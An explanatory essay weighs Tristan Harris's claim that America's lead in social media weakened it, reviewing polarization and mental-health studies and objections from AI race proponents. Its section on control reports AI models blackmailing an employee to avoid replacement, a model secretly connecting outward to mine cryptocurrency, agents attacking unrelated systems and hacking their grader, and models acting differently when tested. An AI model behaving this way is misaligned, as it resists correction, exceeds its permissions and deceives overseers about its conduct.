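# Tristan Harris's "We Beat China to Social Media" Argument Against Racing on AI

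## What Harris argues, and in what words

Tristan Harris is an American technology ethicist and a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns to change how technology companies design their products. Since the autumn of 2025 he has used the history of social media to argue against the view that the United States must build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) before China does. America beat China to social media, he says, and came out weaker, so beating China to AI need not make it stronger. He thinks what matters is which country applies and governs the technology better. This inference, called the social media argument below, is his answer to race proponents, meaning people who hold that the United States must stay ahead of China in AI, whatever their views on safety.

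Harris attended the same Stanford entrepreneurship program as the co-founders of Instagram and later sold a start-up, Apture, to Google. In *We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes. We Need To Start Protesting!* (2025), a podcast interview transcript from The Singju Post, Harris says he became alarmed while working at Google when an engineer on the Gmail team casually suggested making phones buzz for every email. He wrote a slide deck of more than 130 pages on the company's responsibility for its users' attention and sent it to about 50 people. By the end of the next day, about 500 people were reading it at once, and Google kept him on as a design ethicist.

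Most people know Harris from *The Social Dilemma*, a Netflix documentary about social media. The Milken Institute's short biography, *Tristan Harris*, puts the film's audience at more than 150 million. He turned to AI in January 2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In an interview that The Singju Post (2026) transcribed, he recalled that acquaintances at AI companies had called to warn him that a large jump in capability was coming and that competition between the firms was out of control. He and Aza Raskin, another co-founder of the Center, interviewed about a hundred people in the field, then took a talk called "The AI Dilemma" to New York, Washington and San Francisco.

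### The business model and the race

Harris traces the harms of social media to its engagement-based business model, in which companies earn money by keeping users on a service as long as possible, usually to show them advertisements. He first encountered this model at Apture, which made a small add-on for news sites. The publishers' only question was whether it increased the time readers spent on the page, because attention meant revenue. With every swipe on a service such as TikTok, software uses what billions of other people have watched to predict which video is most likely to keep the user scrolling. An enraging video that holds attention better than a calm one spreads further, even if nobody at the company wants it to. Competition keeps the practice in place, because a company that gives up autoplaying video loses users to one that doesn't.

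In a question-and-answer session from the Center for Humane Technology, Harris said that the companies wanted to dominate the market for attention and that profit alone does not explain their behavior. He also treats their business model as a choice. *Tristan Harris on the need to change the incentives of social media*, an interview by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, discusses paid subscriptions as one alternative, which would give engineers more reason to please users and less to please advertisers.

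In AI, companies are competing for a different prize. Several say they aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. Harris describes their competition as a loop. A company releases an impressive model and attracts users, which helps it raise money. The money pays for chips and the best researchers, the usage supplies training data, and the company uses all of these to build its next model. A company that paused to apply its existing model to, say, factory work would fall behind the most advanced models and lose its investors.

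Harris (2025) argues in *The Narrow Path* that countries race toward AGI because an advance in general intelligence would speed up research in every field at once, whereas an advance in rocketry does nothing for biotechnology. The companies also hope to automate AI research itself, so that each system helps to build a better one. Whoever did this first might then gain a decisive advantage, a lead so large that rivals could no longer resist or catch up. Harris reports this as the belief of people at the top of the industry. He adds that every other downside seems small to them, because they imagine the alternative as living under an AGI built by someone with worse values.

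### Four interviews

In October 2025 Harris put the argument to Ian Bremmer, the political scientist who hosts *GZERO World*. Bremmer had asked what could plausibly limit the harm from AI, given the money behind it. Harris started with China, because the fear of losing to China is the standard reason for leaving the companies alone. He said that a country that rolls out AI in ways that damage children's mental health, or that let pupils use it to do their homework and their thinking for them, will in time be a weaker civilization. He then drew a comparison with social media, in GZERO Media's *The risks of reckless AI rollout with Tristan Harris*: "We beat China to social media." He asked whether that had made America stronger or weaker, and answered, "It made us radically weaker." The real race, he said, is over "who's better at applying and governing" the technology.

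That autumn, Chivvis and Kahl (2025) also asked what it means to beat China in AI. They discussed the question in *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race*, a podcast episode from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank.

A month later, in late November 2025, Steven Bartlett, host of *The Diary of a CEO*, put the case for racing to Harris bluntly. If America slows down and China reaches AGI first, he said, "we're going to be their lapdog." Harris's answer is the fullest version of his argument because he gives a cause. He said social media had led to anxiety, polarization and poor concentration, among other results, because "we did not govern the impact of that technology well." The country that works out how to govern the technology, he said, "wins in a kind of comprehensive sense." Bartlett objected that you have to make the technology before you can govern it, and so have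 to get to AGI first. "Well, or you don't," Harris replied, and turned to China's interest in narrow, practical uses of AI.

On Chris Williamson's podcast *Modern Wisdom*, which The Singju Post (2026) transcribed on 2 April 2026, Harris added a comparison with steroids. In his comparison, the United States and China are both taking a drug that swells their muscles, by which he meant economic output, while their internal organs fail. He had been talking about mass unemployment and the political upheaval that might follow. Unlike the social media argument, the comparison concerns a future that neither country has reached, and it puts both in the same trouble, so it doesn't indicate which would come out ahead. Harris also conceded that a faster-growing economy can pay for a bigger military and better science, which is why governments chase growth. Later in the conversation he repeated the line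 about social media and likened the result to turning a bazooka on oneself. Williamson called that a Pyrrhic victory, one that ruins the winner, and Harris gladly accepted the phrase.

By the time Tristan Harris appeared on *Making Sense*, in an episode released on 10 April 2026, the argument was familiar enough for the host, the writer and podcaster Sam Harris, to make it for him. Sam Harris first explained why people find the logic of the race compelling: if superintelligence arrives in a single step, a lead of two months might be enough to win the world, and an authoritarian state must not have it. Tristan Harris asked how likely it was that anyone would control such a system. Sam Harris then recalled hearing his guest point out that America was first with social media and ask, if that was an arms race, "What exactly did we win?" Tristan Harris agreed and returned to his weapon metaphor,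 this time describing "a psychological bazooka that we flipped around and blew off our own brain."

### Where the line came from

Harris had made parts of this argument before he combined them. In April 2021, he testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee and linked the design of social media platforms to national weakness. In 2024, he spoke at the AI for Good Global Summit, a United Nations conference. In *Tristan Harris at the AI for Good Global Summit*, Omoro reports that he compared the rush among AI companies to the early days of social media, when the pursuit of engagement led to misinformation and addiction. Omoro's summary includes nothing about winning or losing to China.

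The line about China is also missing from the TED talk that Harris gave in Vancouver on 9 April 2025, although social media frames the talk from beginning to end. Neither the published text, *The Narrow Path*, nor the transcript of the talk as he delivered it, Harris's *Why AI Is Our Ultimate Test and Greatest Invitation* (2025), contains it. He instead used the comparison with social media to argue that people had looked at what it made possible and ignored what its incentives made probable, and he wanted his audience to avoid the same mistake with AI. He mentioned China to say that people building AI there would feel as uneasy as anyone in the room if they knew the same facts.

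Harris next stated the conclusion about governance without the history. In early August 2025 he told the television host Bill Maher that the contest with China was about "who's better at governing the technology," as InsideHook's *Bill Maher Returned From Summer Break With AI On His Mind* reports. He came closer to the social media line on *The Daily Show*, in an appearance that TheTVDB's *Tristan Harris* (2025) dates to 6 October, when he asked Jon Stewart how America could beat China while everyone was consuming AI-generated nonsense. Learning Library's *Incentives, AI, and the Future of Humane Tech*, a machine transcript, gives his words as "the way we beat China is we actually get this right." The earliest traced use of the social media line is in the Bremmer interview, from which GZERO Media (2025) published the passage on 28 October. Harris gives many interviews, so an earlier use may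 exist.

### The premises, and how far they reach

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. The United States led the world in social media.
2. It became weaker as a result.
3. The cause was poor governance of the technology.
4. AI is like social media in the relevant respects.
5. So leading in AI need not make the United States stronger.

Harris says or accepts the first two of these every time. He spells out the cause to Bartlett, to Williamson and to Sam Harris, and leaves it implicit with Bremmer. He mostly takes the likeness between AI and social media for granted in these passages, but he has grounds for it. The software that chooses the next video is a kind of AI, and he calls it humanity's "first contact" with the technology. At a 2015 conference of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, he was annoyed that people worried about a future runaway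 AI when, in his view, social media already was one. He also sees the old incentive returning. Makers of chatbots want people to keep talking even where they show no advertisements, because heavy use yields training data and impresses investors.

He also tells the same interviewers that AI is unlike every earlier technology, chiefly because nobody can reliably control it. This is in tension with his analogy to social media but doesn't refute it. Premise 4 only requires that AI resemble social media in one respect, which is that a country's benefit from the technology depends on how it deploys and governs it as well as on when it gets it. Race proponents argue most forcefully that the differences outweigh this resemblance.

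Harris argues by counterexample. Much talk of an AI race rests on the general rule that whoever is first to a powerful technology comes out stronger. If premises 1 and 2 are true, the rule has at least one exception, which can be established without mentioning AI. Premise 4 gives a reason to think AI could be another exception. It cannot show that AI will be one, which is why the conclusion is worded "need not."

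Harris also uses "weaker" in two senses without marking the change, which affects what follows from his argument. The damage he lists is internal: anxious young people, citizens who distrust one another, and poor concentration. It can leave a country weaker than it would otherwise have been, but a contest with China depends on relative strength, and the country could still be ahead of its rival.

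The conclusion in step 5 is modest, but a listener could easily take some of Harris's phrasing to mean something stronger, such as that leading in AI does not matter at all. He told Bremmer flatly that "we're not in a race for technology." To Bartlett he made the more modest claim that the race was not "just" for technological advantage. His answers to direct questions are modest too. When Bremmer asked, Harris said he did not want to hold back industrial uses of AI. He counted narrow applications that raise output, or that keep the American military "in parity" with its rival, among the things a country needs. Parity is less than a lead, but wanting it implies that relative position matters. AGI is the exception. With "Well, or you don't," Harris does deny that the United States must get there first, but he defends that denial by pointing to narrow AI as an alternative and to the difficulty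 of controlling AGI, and relies little on social media.

The other strong conclusion is that the United States should slow down. Harris favors doing this through an agreement. He told Bartlett that he saw no way out unless the leading powers agreed to pause, slow down or set red lines. His reason was that China would be building the same uncontrollable systems as America, so neither country would gain by arriving first. That argument doesn't depend on the history of social media, which, as Harris tells it, gives little support to delay alone. In *The Narrow Path* he blames the harms on the business model and on specific design choices. His account gives no reason to expect a better result if American companies had launched the same platforms five years later on the same model.

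## Whether leading in social media weakened the United States

American companies built the platforms that came to dominate social media almost everywhere outside China, including Facebook, YouTube, Instagram and Twitter (now X). Harris's first premise is true in that sense. "We beat China" is less precise, because the two countries' companies rarely competed for the same users. China blocked Facebook, Twitter and YouTube in 2009, and Chinese firms served the domestic market.

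The second premise, that the United States became weaker as a result, is much harder to test because nobody can observe the last twenty years without Facebook. Researchers have paid people to leave a platform, changed what people see on it, or compared places where it arrived earlier and later. Unlike a simple comparison of heavy and light users, these methods can identify causes. But most of them measure effects on individuals over a few weeks, while Harris's claim is about a country over two decades.

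### Polarization

Most of this research measures affective polarization, which is dislike of people who support the other political party, rather than disagreement over policy. The largest experiment on leaving social media took place before the 2020 presidential election. For *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a randomly chosen 27 percent $150 to stay off it for six weeks. The rest were offered $25 to stay off for only the first week, so the comparison measures the effect of five additional weeks off the platform.

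Leaving Facebook lowered affective polarization by 0.031 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram lowered it by 0.030. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average, and researchers often call an effect of 0.2 standard deviations small. Neither result was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. The effects on disagreement over policy were also close to zero.

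Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that affective polarization in the United States has grown by 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. If the Facebook effect is real, five weeks away from the platform undid about a year and a half of that growth. The experiment can't show whether such effects add up over years of use, or what would happen if everyone left at once. An earlier, smaller experiment before the 2018 midterm elections found that leaving Facebook reduced disagreement over policy by 0.10 standard deviations. One possible reason for the difference is that people get so much political content from other sources during a presidential campaign.

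Academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also ran experiments in which people stayed on the platforms but saw different content. According to Tech Policy Press's guide to the project, one team hypothesized that showing posts in reverse chronological order, without an algorithm choosing them, would reduce polarization. The results, published in July 2023, showed no detectable effect, even though people saw quite different political content and used the platforms less. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports that removing political advertisements for six weeks also had no detectable effect on polarization in a sample of more than 60,000 users.

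An experiment on X suggests why switching off a feed algorithm might have so little measurable effect. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid American users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 of them finished. People who moved onto the algorithmic feed shifted toward conservative positions on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations and became more likely to follow conservative accounts. People who moved off it did not shift the other way. The researchers found that users keep following the accounts they discovered through the algorithm, so it continues to influence them after it is switched off.

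Even so, affective polarization did not change significantly in either direction. Gauthier and colleagues note that another team did change it on X by using a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up or down the feed. The posts people see can therefore affect how much they dislike the other side, although X's own algorithm did not measurably increase that dislike compared with a chronological feed. These results give some support to Harris's emphasis on design, and rather less to his claim about how much damage existing designs have done.

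### Why countries with the same platforms diverged

If social media were the main cause of affective polarization, it should have followed roughly similar trends in countries that use the same platforms. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, in *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, combined 149 surveys from twelve developed democracies over about four decades. In 1978 the average American partisan rated their own party 27.4 points above the other on a scale from 0 to 100. By 2020 the gap was 56.3 points. In the baseline comparison, affective polarization rose less steeply in five of the other countries and fell in six, including Britain, Sweden and Germany.

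The timing fits Harris's argument better. The American trend was about 2.8 points a decade before 2000 and 9.3 points a decade after it. Since 2000, the trend has been upward in all twelve countries except Britain and Germany. But most of these estimates rest on only a handful of surveys, and only the American rise is statistically distinguishable from zero. Also, most people didn't have a social media account until well after 2000.

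Boxell and colleagues then checked whether polarization had risen most in the countries where its suspected causes had grown most. They found no such link for internet use. The closest match was with polarization among politicians. In a 2020 draft covering nine countries, they had concluded that the pattern fitted causes more distinctive to the United States, such as partisan cable news and growing racial divisions, better than universal ones. The abstract of the published version omits that inference, and twelve countries are too few to settle the matter.

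A platform's algorithm can favor the same political side in many countries without producing the same politics. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) describes an experiment in which nearly two million daily active accounts kept a chronological feed. In six of the seven countries studied, Twitter's algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. Social media may magnify conflicts that a country's parties and broadcasters already supply, which would fit this evidence. It would then have done more damage in the United States because there was more conflict to magnify. This is a conjecture, but if it is right, social media could matter without being the main cause.

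### Mental health and loneliness

The evidence of harm is stronger for mental health. Facebook opened to American colleges at different times between 2004 and 2006, so Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, could compare students at colleges that had it with students at colleges that did not have it yet. They combined the arrival dates at 775 colleges with seventeen rounds of a national student health survey. Facebook's arrival raised an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about 22 percent of the effect of losing a job. That is equivalent to raising the share of students with depression from 25 to 27 percent.

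The design has an advantage over paying individuals to quit, since it measures what happens when a whole community starts using a platform. Braghieri and colleagues calculate, under what they call relatively strong assumptions, that Facebook's arrival accounts for about 24 percent of the rise in severe depression among college students over two decades. They think the cause was students comparing themselves unfavorably with others. Effects were larger for students who lived off campus and for poorer students, who had more reason to feel left out.

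According to *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), Facebook then had no feed of content and no general photo sharing. It is therefore risky to apply the estimate to Instagram or TikTok, whose effects might be larger or smaller. The difference also complicates Harris's explanation, since these students became unhappier without software choosing posts to keep them scrolling.

For later versions of the platforms, the best evidence is the 2020 deactivation experiment, which also asked participants how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports that leaving Facebook improved an index of the three by 0.060 standard deviations. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests. For comparison, the average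 psychological intervention improves people's emotional state by 0.27, and young Americans' emotional state, measured on a different index, worsened by 0.37 between 2008 and 2022. Quitting Facebook therefore had a real but small average benefit. Exploratory results suggest that the benefit of quitting Instagram was larger among women aged 18 to 24.

The three questions did not cover loneliness, but records of how people used the time they saved are relevant to it. Allcott and colleagues found that people who left Instagram spent all of that time on other phone apps, and people who left Facebook spent most of it on them. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether social media makes people lonely by replacing time with friends, because participants gained little time away from their phones.

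The sharpest dispute is over teenagers, whom the deactivation experiment did not include. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist, and Zachary Rausch argue in *Social media is harming adolescents* (2026) that the harm is large enough to change the mental health of whole populations. They cite seven lines of evidence, including surveys of young people, internal company documents and experiments. Critics think the causal evidence is much weaker. The psychologist Candice Odgers, who reviewed Haidt's book on the subject for *Nature* in 2024, wrote that most of the data are correlations and that troubled teenagers may use social media more. Haidt argues that experiments find small effects because the harm falls on groups. A girl who quits Instagram while all her friends stay on it loses touch with them, so her mood may not improve even if everyone would be happier without it. That would also explain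 why studies of whole communities find larger effects than studies of individuals, but it is hard to test because it requires taking entire friendship groups offline.

Research on how much people value social media gives Haidt's answer some support. In *Social media, wasting time, and product traps* (2026), Sunstein reports that people would pay far less to use social media than they would demand to give it up. He concludes that many use it because others do and would be better off if everyone used it less. Deseret News (2026) reports that most American college students in one sample wished the platforms did not exist.

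### Institutions and concentration

Harris's claim that social media weakened American institutions has less evidence behind it. Allcott and colleagues asked people whether they thought elections were free from fraud and foreign influence, along with other questions about legitimacy. Staying off Facebook or Instagram made no significant difference, and the results rule out an average effect larger than 0.04 standard deviations. The null result is notable because the experiment ran during a campaign in which Donald Trump was already warning of fraud. In a secondary analysis, people who left Facebook became less likely to believe that millions of fraudulent ballots had been cast. They also knew less about real news.

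Polarization could weaken institutions indirectly, by making government less effective. Boxell and colleagues cite a 2018 survey in which more than 70 percent of foreign policy opinion leaders called polarization a critical threat to the United States and ranked it above foreign nuclear programs. Polarization is the most direct route from the harms Harris lists to national weakness, but this link depends on social media having caused much of the polarization, which the experiments have not confirmed.

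The closest evidence on concentration comes from Braghieri and colleagues, who report that after Facebook arrived at colleges, more students said poor mental health had hurt their academic work. But they found no significant evidence that disruptive internet use caused the decline in mental health.

### Whether leadership was the cause

Even if social media did all the damage Harris describes, it wouldn't follow that leading in it hurt the United States. Showing that would require comparing the United States with countries that did not lead and with countries that governed the technology differently.

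| | Governed it well | Governed it badly |
|---|---|---|
| **Led in social media** | No example | United States, on Harris's account |
| **Did not lead** | China, possibly | Much of Europe in the 2010s |

European countries mostly imported American platforms and, until the European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022, had no common law on how large platforms manage the risks they create. They had problems similar to those in the United States. Braghieri and colleagues cite research showing that fast internet access increased mental disorders among young adults in Italy, and other work linking the spread of VK, Russia's home-grown platform, to hate crimes. Deseret News reports a study of 15-year-olds in 47 countries in which those who used social media for more than seven hours a day had much lower well-being than those who used it for less than an hour. The study shows only a correlation,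 but most of the countries it covered had no leading platform of their own.

The harm seems to come from using social media, wherever the company is based. This fits Harris's argument in one respect, since he blames governance rather than leadership itself. But it also leaves a gap in it, because if Americans would have used foreign platforms just as heavily, the United States would have suffered much the same harm without leading, and would not have earned the profits.

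Leading in social media might have made the United States worse at governing it, which would close some of that gap. A government has more reason to go easy on domestic companies than on foreign ones, and domestic companies have more money and standing to lobby it. Europe has regulated the platforms more heavily than Congress has, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

The empty cell in the table is a bigger problem for the third premise. No country has led the world in social media and governed it well, so nobody knows how much better the United States could have done. Affective polarization fell in Germany, one of the importers, but the decline began before 2000, so later rules for platforms can't have caused it.

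### How well China governed

China kept foreign platforms out, and it has imposed limits that no American government has attempted. In 2021 ByteDance limited users under 14 to 40 minutes a day on Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, and shut them out overnight. The same year the government allowed anyone under 18 to play online games only from 8 to 9 in the evening on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

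Strict rules do not always work, and children can get around them by borrowing an adult's account. In a 2023 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, David Zendle and colleagues examined the 2019 version of China's gaming limits. They used records of more than seven billion hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy play had become less common, though the records did not show which players were minors. The study covers games, not social media, and the 2021 limits are tighter, but it is still a reason not to assume that China's stricter rules have made its teenagers healthier.

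The censorship system that keeps foreign platforms out of China also suppresses information the country needs. At the end of December 2019, Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues on the messaging service WeChat about patients with a SARS-like illness. Police reprimanded him for spreading rumors. The illness was COVID-19, and he died of it in February 2020. Silencing early warnings is a serious weakness in a government, so China belongs in the "governed well" cell only if one counts its limits on children's screen time and ignores its censorship.

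### What leadership brought, and what TikTok adds

Whether leading in social media weakened the United States depends partly on what the country gained from it. Meta alone made a profit of about $62 billion in 2024. Advertising money from social media paid for data centers and attracted researchers. Facebook's AI laboratory created PyTorch, a software library that AI developers around the world use. American companies also wrote the rules on what billions of foreigners may say online, and the American government can compel these companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad.

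Washington's reaction to TikTok shows how much it values that position. The Chinese-owned app had a huge American audience, and officials worried that Beijing could obtain users' data or influence what they saw. In 2024 President Biden signed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban. Trump had supported a ban but then appeared to change his mind, according to ChinaFile's *Tick Tock for TikTok* (2024). The Chinese government approved a sale in December 2025, according to Techdirt's *TikTok Deal Done And It’s Somehow The Shittiest Possible Outcome* (2025), and American and allied investors took control the following month.

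ByteDance kept a 19.9 percent stake in TikTok's U.S. business after the sale, and the app stayed the same for users. A minority stake gives ByteDance less control than full ownership did, so Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) goes too far in treating this outcome as proof that the security fears were never serious. But the sale addressed only who controls the platform, not the features that Harris objects to, and American teenagers can scroll through TikTok for as long as before.

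TikTok is evidence that leadership matters, because a country that depends on a rival's platform faces a risk that the platform's home country does not. But American ownership doesn't guarantee that a feed will serve American interests. In the X experiment, Gauthier and colleagues found that moving to the algorithmic feed made Americans' views of the war in Ukraine more favorable to the Kremlin by 0.12 standard deviations.

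### How much of the three premises survives

Harris's first premise, that the United States beat China to social media, holds for the 2000s and 2010s, though China was mostly running a separate race and later won many American users through TikTok. The evidence doesn't support his second premise, that winning made the country "radically weaker", because nobody has weighed the harms of social media against the profits, talent and influence that leadership brought. Social media probably harmed the mental health of some young Americans, and Facebook's arrival at colleges is good evidence of that. The experiments give much less reason to think that it drove polarization or destroyed trust in elections, though they could miss effects that build up slowly or affect a whole society.

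On the third premise, experiments show that design can make a difference, but no country has yet shown what good governance of social media would achieve. The history supports the claim that being first did not protect the United States from the technology's harms, but that claim is weaker than the counterexample Harris needs.

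## Why race proponents say AI is different, and how Harris replies

Race proponents could accept everything Harris says about social media and still want to beat China to AI. They would only have to reject his fourth premise, that the two technologies are alike in the respects that matter. None of them appears to have publicly answered his comparison, so the objections here are inferred from the reasons President Trump, his Treasury secretary and others have given for thinking the United States must win.

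### Military and cyber power

Race proponents expect leading in AI to give a country the means to break into another country's power grid, and more, which leading in social media never did. In September 2026 Trump told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins AI wins." The same month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience in Washington that if China pulled ahead, "nothing else matters." Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, said that if China took the lead, it would strengthen its weapons and step up cyberattacks on American industry. Elgan (2026), in *Let’s compete with China on AI social impact*, quotes all three to disagree with them.

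Bessent's view is less absolute than that quotation suggests. In June he called a Chinese lead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). By early October he was still criticizing AI "alarmism" but granted that safe development and closer cooperation with China were desirable (International Business Times, 2026, *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns*).

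Some evidence already supports the cyber part of this objection. On *Making Sense* in April 2026, Sam Harris described a new model that the AI company Anthropic thought unsafe to release to the public, according to The Singju Post's transcript. It could find software flaws that developers had missed for decades, so Anthropic was giving it to companies such as Microsoft to study. Tristan Harris added that the flaws affected every major operating system and web browser. Whoever finds such a flaw first can repair it or use it to break in.

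A country whose models can do this has an advantage over a rival with neither similar models nor good defenses, and that advantage doesn't depend on how well it protects its teenagers. The case also partly supports Harris, because Anthropic held the model back and gave other companies a chance to repair their software before attackers could use the same tool. A country's gain from such a model therefore depends on how people manage its release as well as on who builds it first.

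Harris accepts much of the military case. He told Bartlett that AI is "like a power pump" for economic, scientific and military advantage, according to The Singju Post. In GZERO World's *The Dangers of Unchecked AI* (2025), Bremmer suggested that the government should speed up industrial and military uses of AI, where a major Chinese advantage would threaten national security. Harris agreed that the United States should match China in both, "to have maximum deterrence of future wars." He also warned that a race to build autonomous weapons could lead to a world war.

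This concession may commit him to more than he intends. He wants the United States to apply AI to particular tasks and stay out of the race to AGI. But he also told Bartlett that whoever had AGI could apply it to military planning and hacking. If the best military and cyber tools come from frontier AI, a country has to stay close to its rival at the frontier to match it in those uses. And a government that aims only for parity will end up behind if it underestimates its rival.

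### Whether second place would be permanent

America's lead in social media was never secure, as TikTok's success with American users showed. But a lead in AI might be permanent, as Sam Harris argued about a two-month lead in superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). According to the Singju Post's transcript, he said the lead would confer real power only if the system was "sufficiently aligned with the interests of whoever develops it."

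Some observers doubt that a lead would be so decisive. Sweet (2026), in *Who'll win AI race?*, reports that the economist Jason Furman thinks being first will probably matter only in some areas, and that AI systems going rogue would be a problem for both countries. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, points out that one country could have the best model while the other has AI in more of its factories and hospitals. The best model in September might be second best in October. Even a lasting lead in software would not produce an army of drones without minerals, factories and trained military units.

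These are good reasons not to equate topping a leaderboard with national power. They are weaker if AI can speed up AI research, because a small lead could then grow instead of disappearing with the next release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. A decisive advantage is far from certain, but nobody can safely rule it out.

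Tristan Harris doesn't try to rule it out, but he disputes Sam Harris's condition. He says people who worry that China will "build it" if America doesn't are switching from one kind of AI to another without saying so. America would be giving up AI that nobody can control, but they imagine China building AI that obeys the Chinese government. He told Sam Harris, "In the race between the US and China, AI will win." If neither country can control the technology, China would gain no weapon, only the same danger that America had avoided building.

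Tristan Harris illustrated the point with a story he credits to the historian Yuval Harari. After the Romans left Britain, the weakened Britons hired Saxon mercenaries to fight off the Picts and Scots, who were attacking from the north. The Saxons were strong enough to defeat the attackers and then take the country. Tristan Harris likened AI to the Saxons. Sam Harris compared this to rich men who hire Navy SEALs to guard their bunkers and expect to keep giving the orders after society collapses.

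The story of the Britons hiring the Saxons to fight the Picts comes from the sixth-century monk Gildas, and historians doubt that events were so simple. It illustrates the danger of relying on a stronger helper, but the Picts were a real enemy, and the story offers no better way of dealing with them. Harris's reply about control has the same gap. If nobody can control advanced AI, winning the race is worthless, but losing it is no safer, because an uncontrolled Chinese system could harm Americans too. His reply is therefore a better argument for an agreement with China than for America slowing down alone.

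### Control and governance are different problems

On *Making Sense*, Harris went straight from the weapon America built with social media to "an AI bazooka that we literally don't know how to control," but the second doesn't follow from the first, because social media companies could control their software. When researchers working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one, the feed changed as they intended. Harris told Bartlett that the recommendation software "went rogue," but it did what the companies built it to do. The companies chose a bad goal, keeping people scrolling, and governments let them pursue it.

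An AI system ignoring its developers' instructions is a different kind of failure, and good laws alone would not fix it. The social media precedent therefore barely supports the claim that nobody can control advanced AI, but Harris has some separate evidence for it.

In his conversation with Sam Harris, Tristan Harris described an experiment in which Anthropic gave a model access to a fictional company's email. The messages revealed a plan to replace the model and contained material it could use against an employee, whom it tried to blackmail. When researchers ran the same test on models from other companies, those models tried blackmail between 79 and 96 percent of the time. Skeptics replied that the researchers had coaxed the models into it. Tristan Harris then cited a case at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, where he said a model had opened a hidden connection to the outside world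 during training and begun mining cryptocurrency.

Amodei also cites an incident he calls OpenAI-Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the software that was grading them. He thinks a more capable swarm that behaved no better could have done catastrophic damage.

These cases show that developers can't yet control their models reliably, but not that they never will. Harris acknowledged that Anthropic had since trained a model to blackmail far less often in the simulation, but added that models increasingly recognize tests and behave differently in them. His own claim is often more limited than "uncontrollable" suggests. He told Sam Harris that developers were "not on track" to control AI and that they would be if they went "slow and steady." On that version, control depends on whether developers can take enough time and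 care while their country is in a race.

### Whether regulation would use up the lead

*Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that in June 2026 David Sacks, the former czar, put the American lead at six to nine months and warned that overregulation could lose it. This might be another difference between AI and social media. A law that set Facebook back by nine months would have reduced its users and profits, but a similar delay in AI could, on Sacks's estimate, put China level or ahead.

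The White House has taken a similar view. In September, Trump rejected calls for a slowdown even though leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supported a coordinated one (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). Outside the administration, Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

Critics reply that China is in a worse position than Sacks's figure suggests. *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle, 2026) compares the worry to a Cold War scare in which Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States. *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* (Hyams, 2026) cites an estimate that Chinese companies own only 5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. Hyams, who sits on the board of a political group that campaigns for AI rules, also argues that Chinese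 companies rely heavily on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. If they advance by copying American models, they will probably slow down when American companies do.

Both sides could be partly right. A country with little computing power can stay six to nine months behind by copying, because copying takes fewer resources than invention. Overtaking would be much harder, because the country would have nobody left to copy. In that case, an American slowdown would shrink the lead, but China would not move ahead at once. Racing would not lengthen the lead much either, because American advances soon reach China and speed up its development too, as Elgan argues. But Chinese developers also do their own research, and nobody knows how quickly they would advance without American models to learn from.

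Hyams also notes that the Trump administration reopened sales of Nvidia's AI chips to China. That is hard to reconcile with the belief that nothing else matters if China pulls ahead.

Some of Harris's proposals would slow the United States much more than others. He told Bremmer that he wanted product liability for AI, restrictions on AI companions for children and stronger protection for whistleblowers. None of these would delay the training of a frontier model much. But he told Sam Harris that there should be jail time for anyone who lets an AI system repeatedly improve itself with no human involved. This would ban the process that race proponents think will decide the contest.

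Social media is good evidence for the first group of rules, which deal with similar products, similar incentives and some of the same children. It does little to support the ban, because to justify that Harris has to show that a self-improving system would escape its makers' control, or at least that the risk of this is too high.

### Amodei's middle position

Amodei agrees with Harris about the danger and with race proponents about China. His September essay asks companies to slow the rate at which they make models more capable, though not to stop training them. He proposes three steps:

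1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them. He says an extra year or two now, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the danger.

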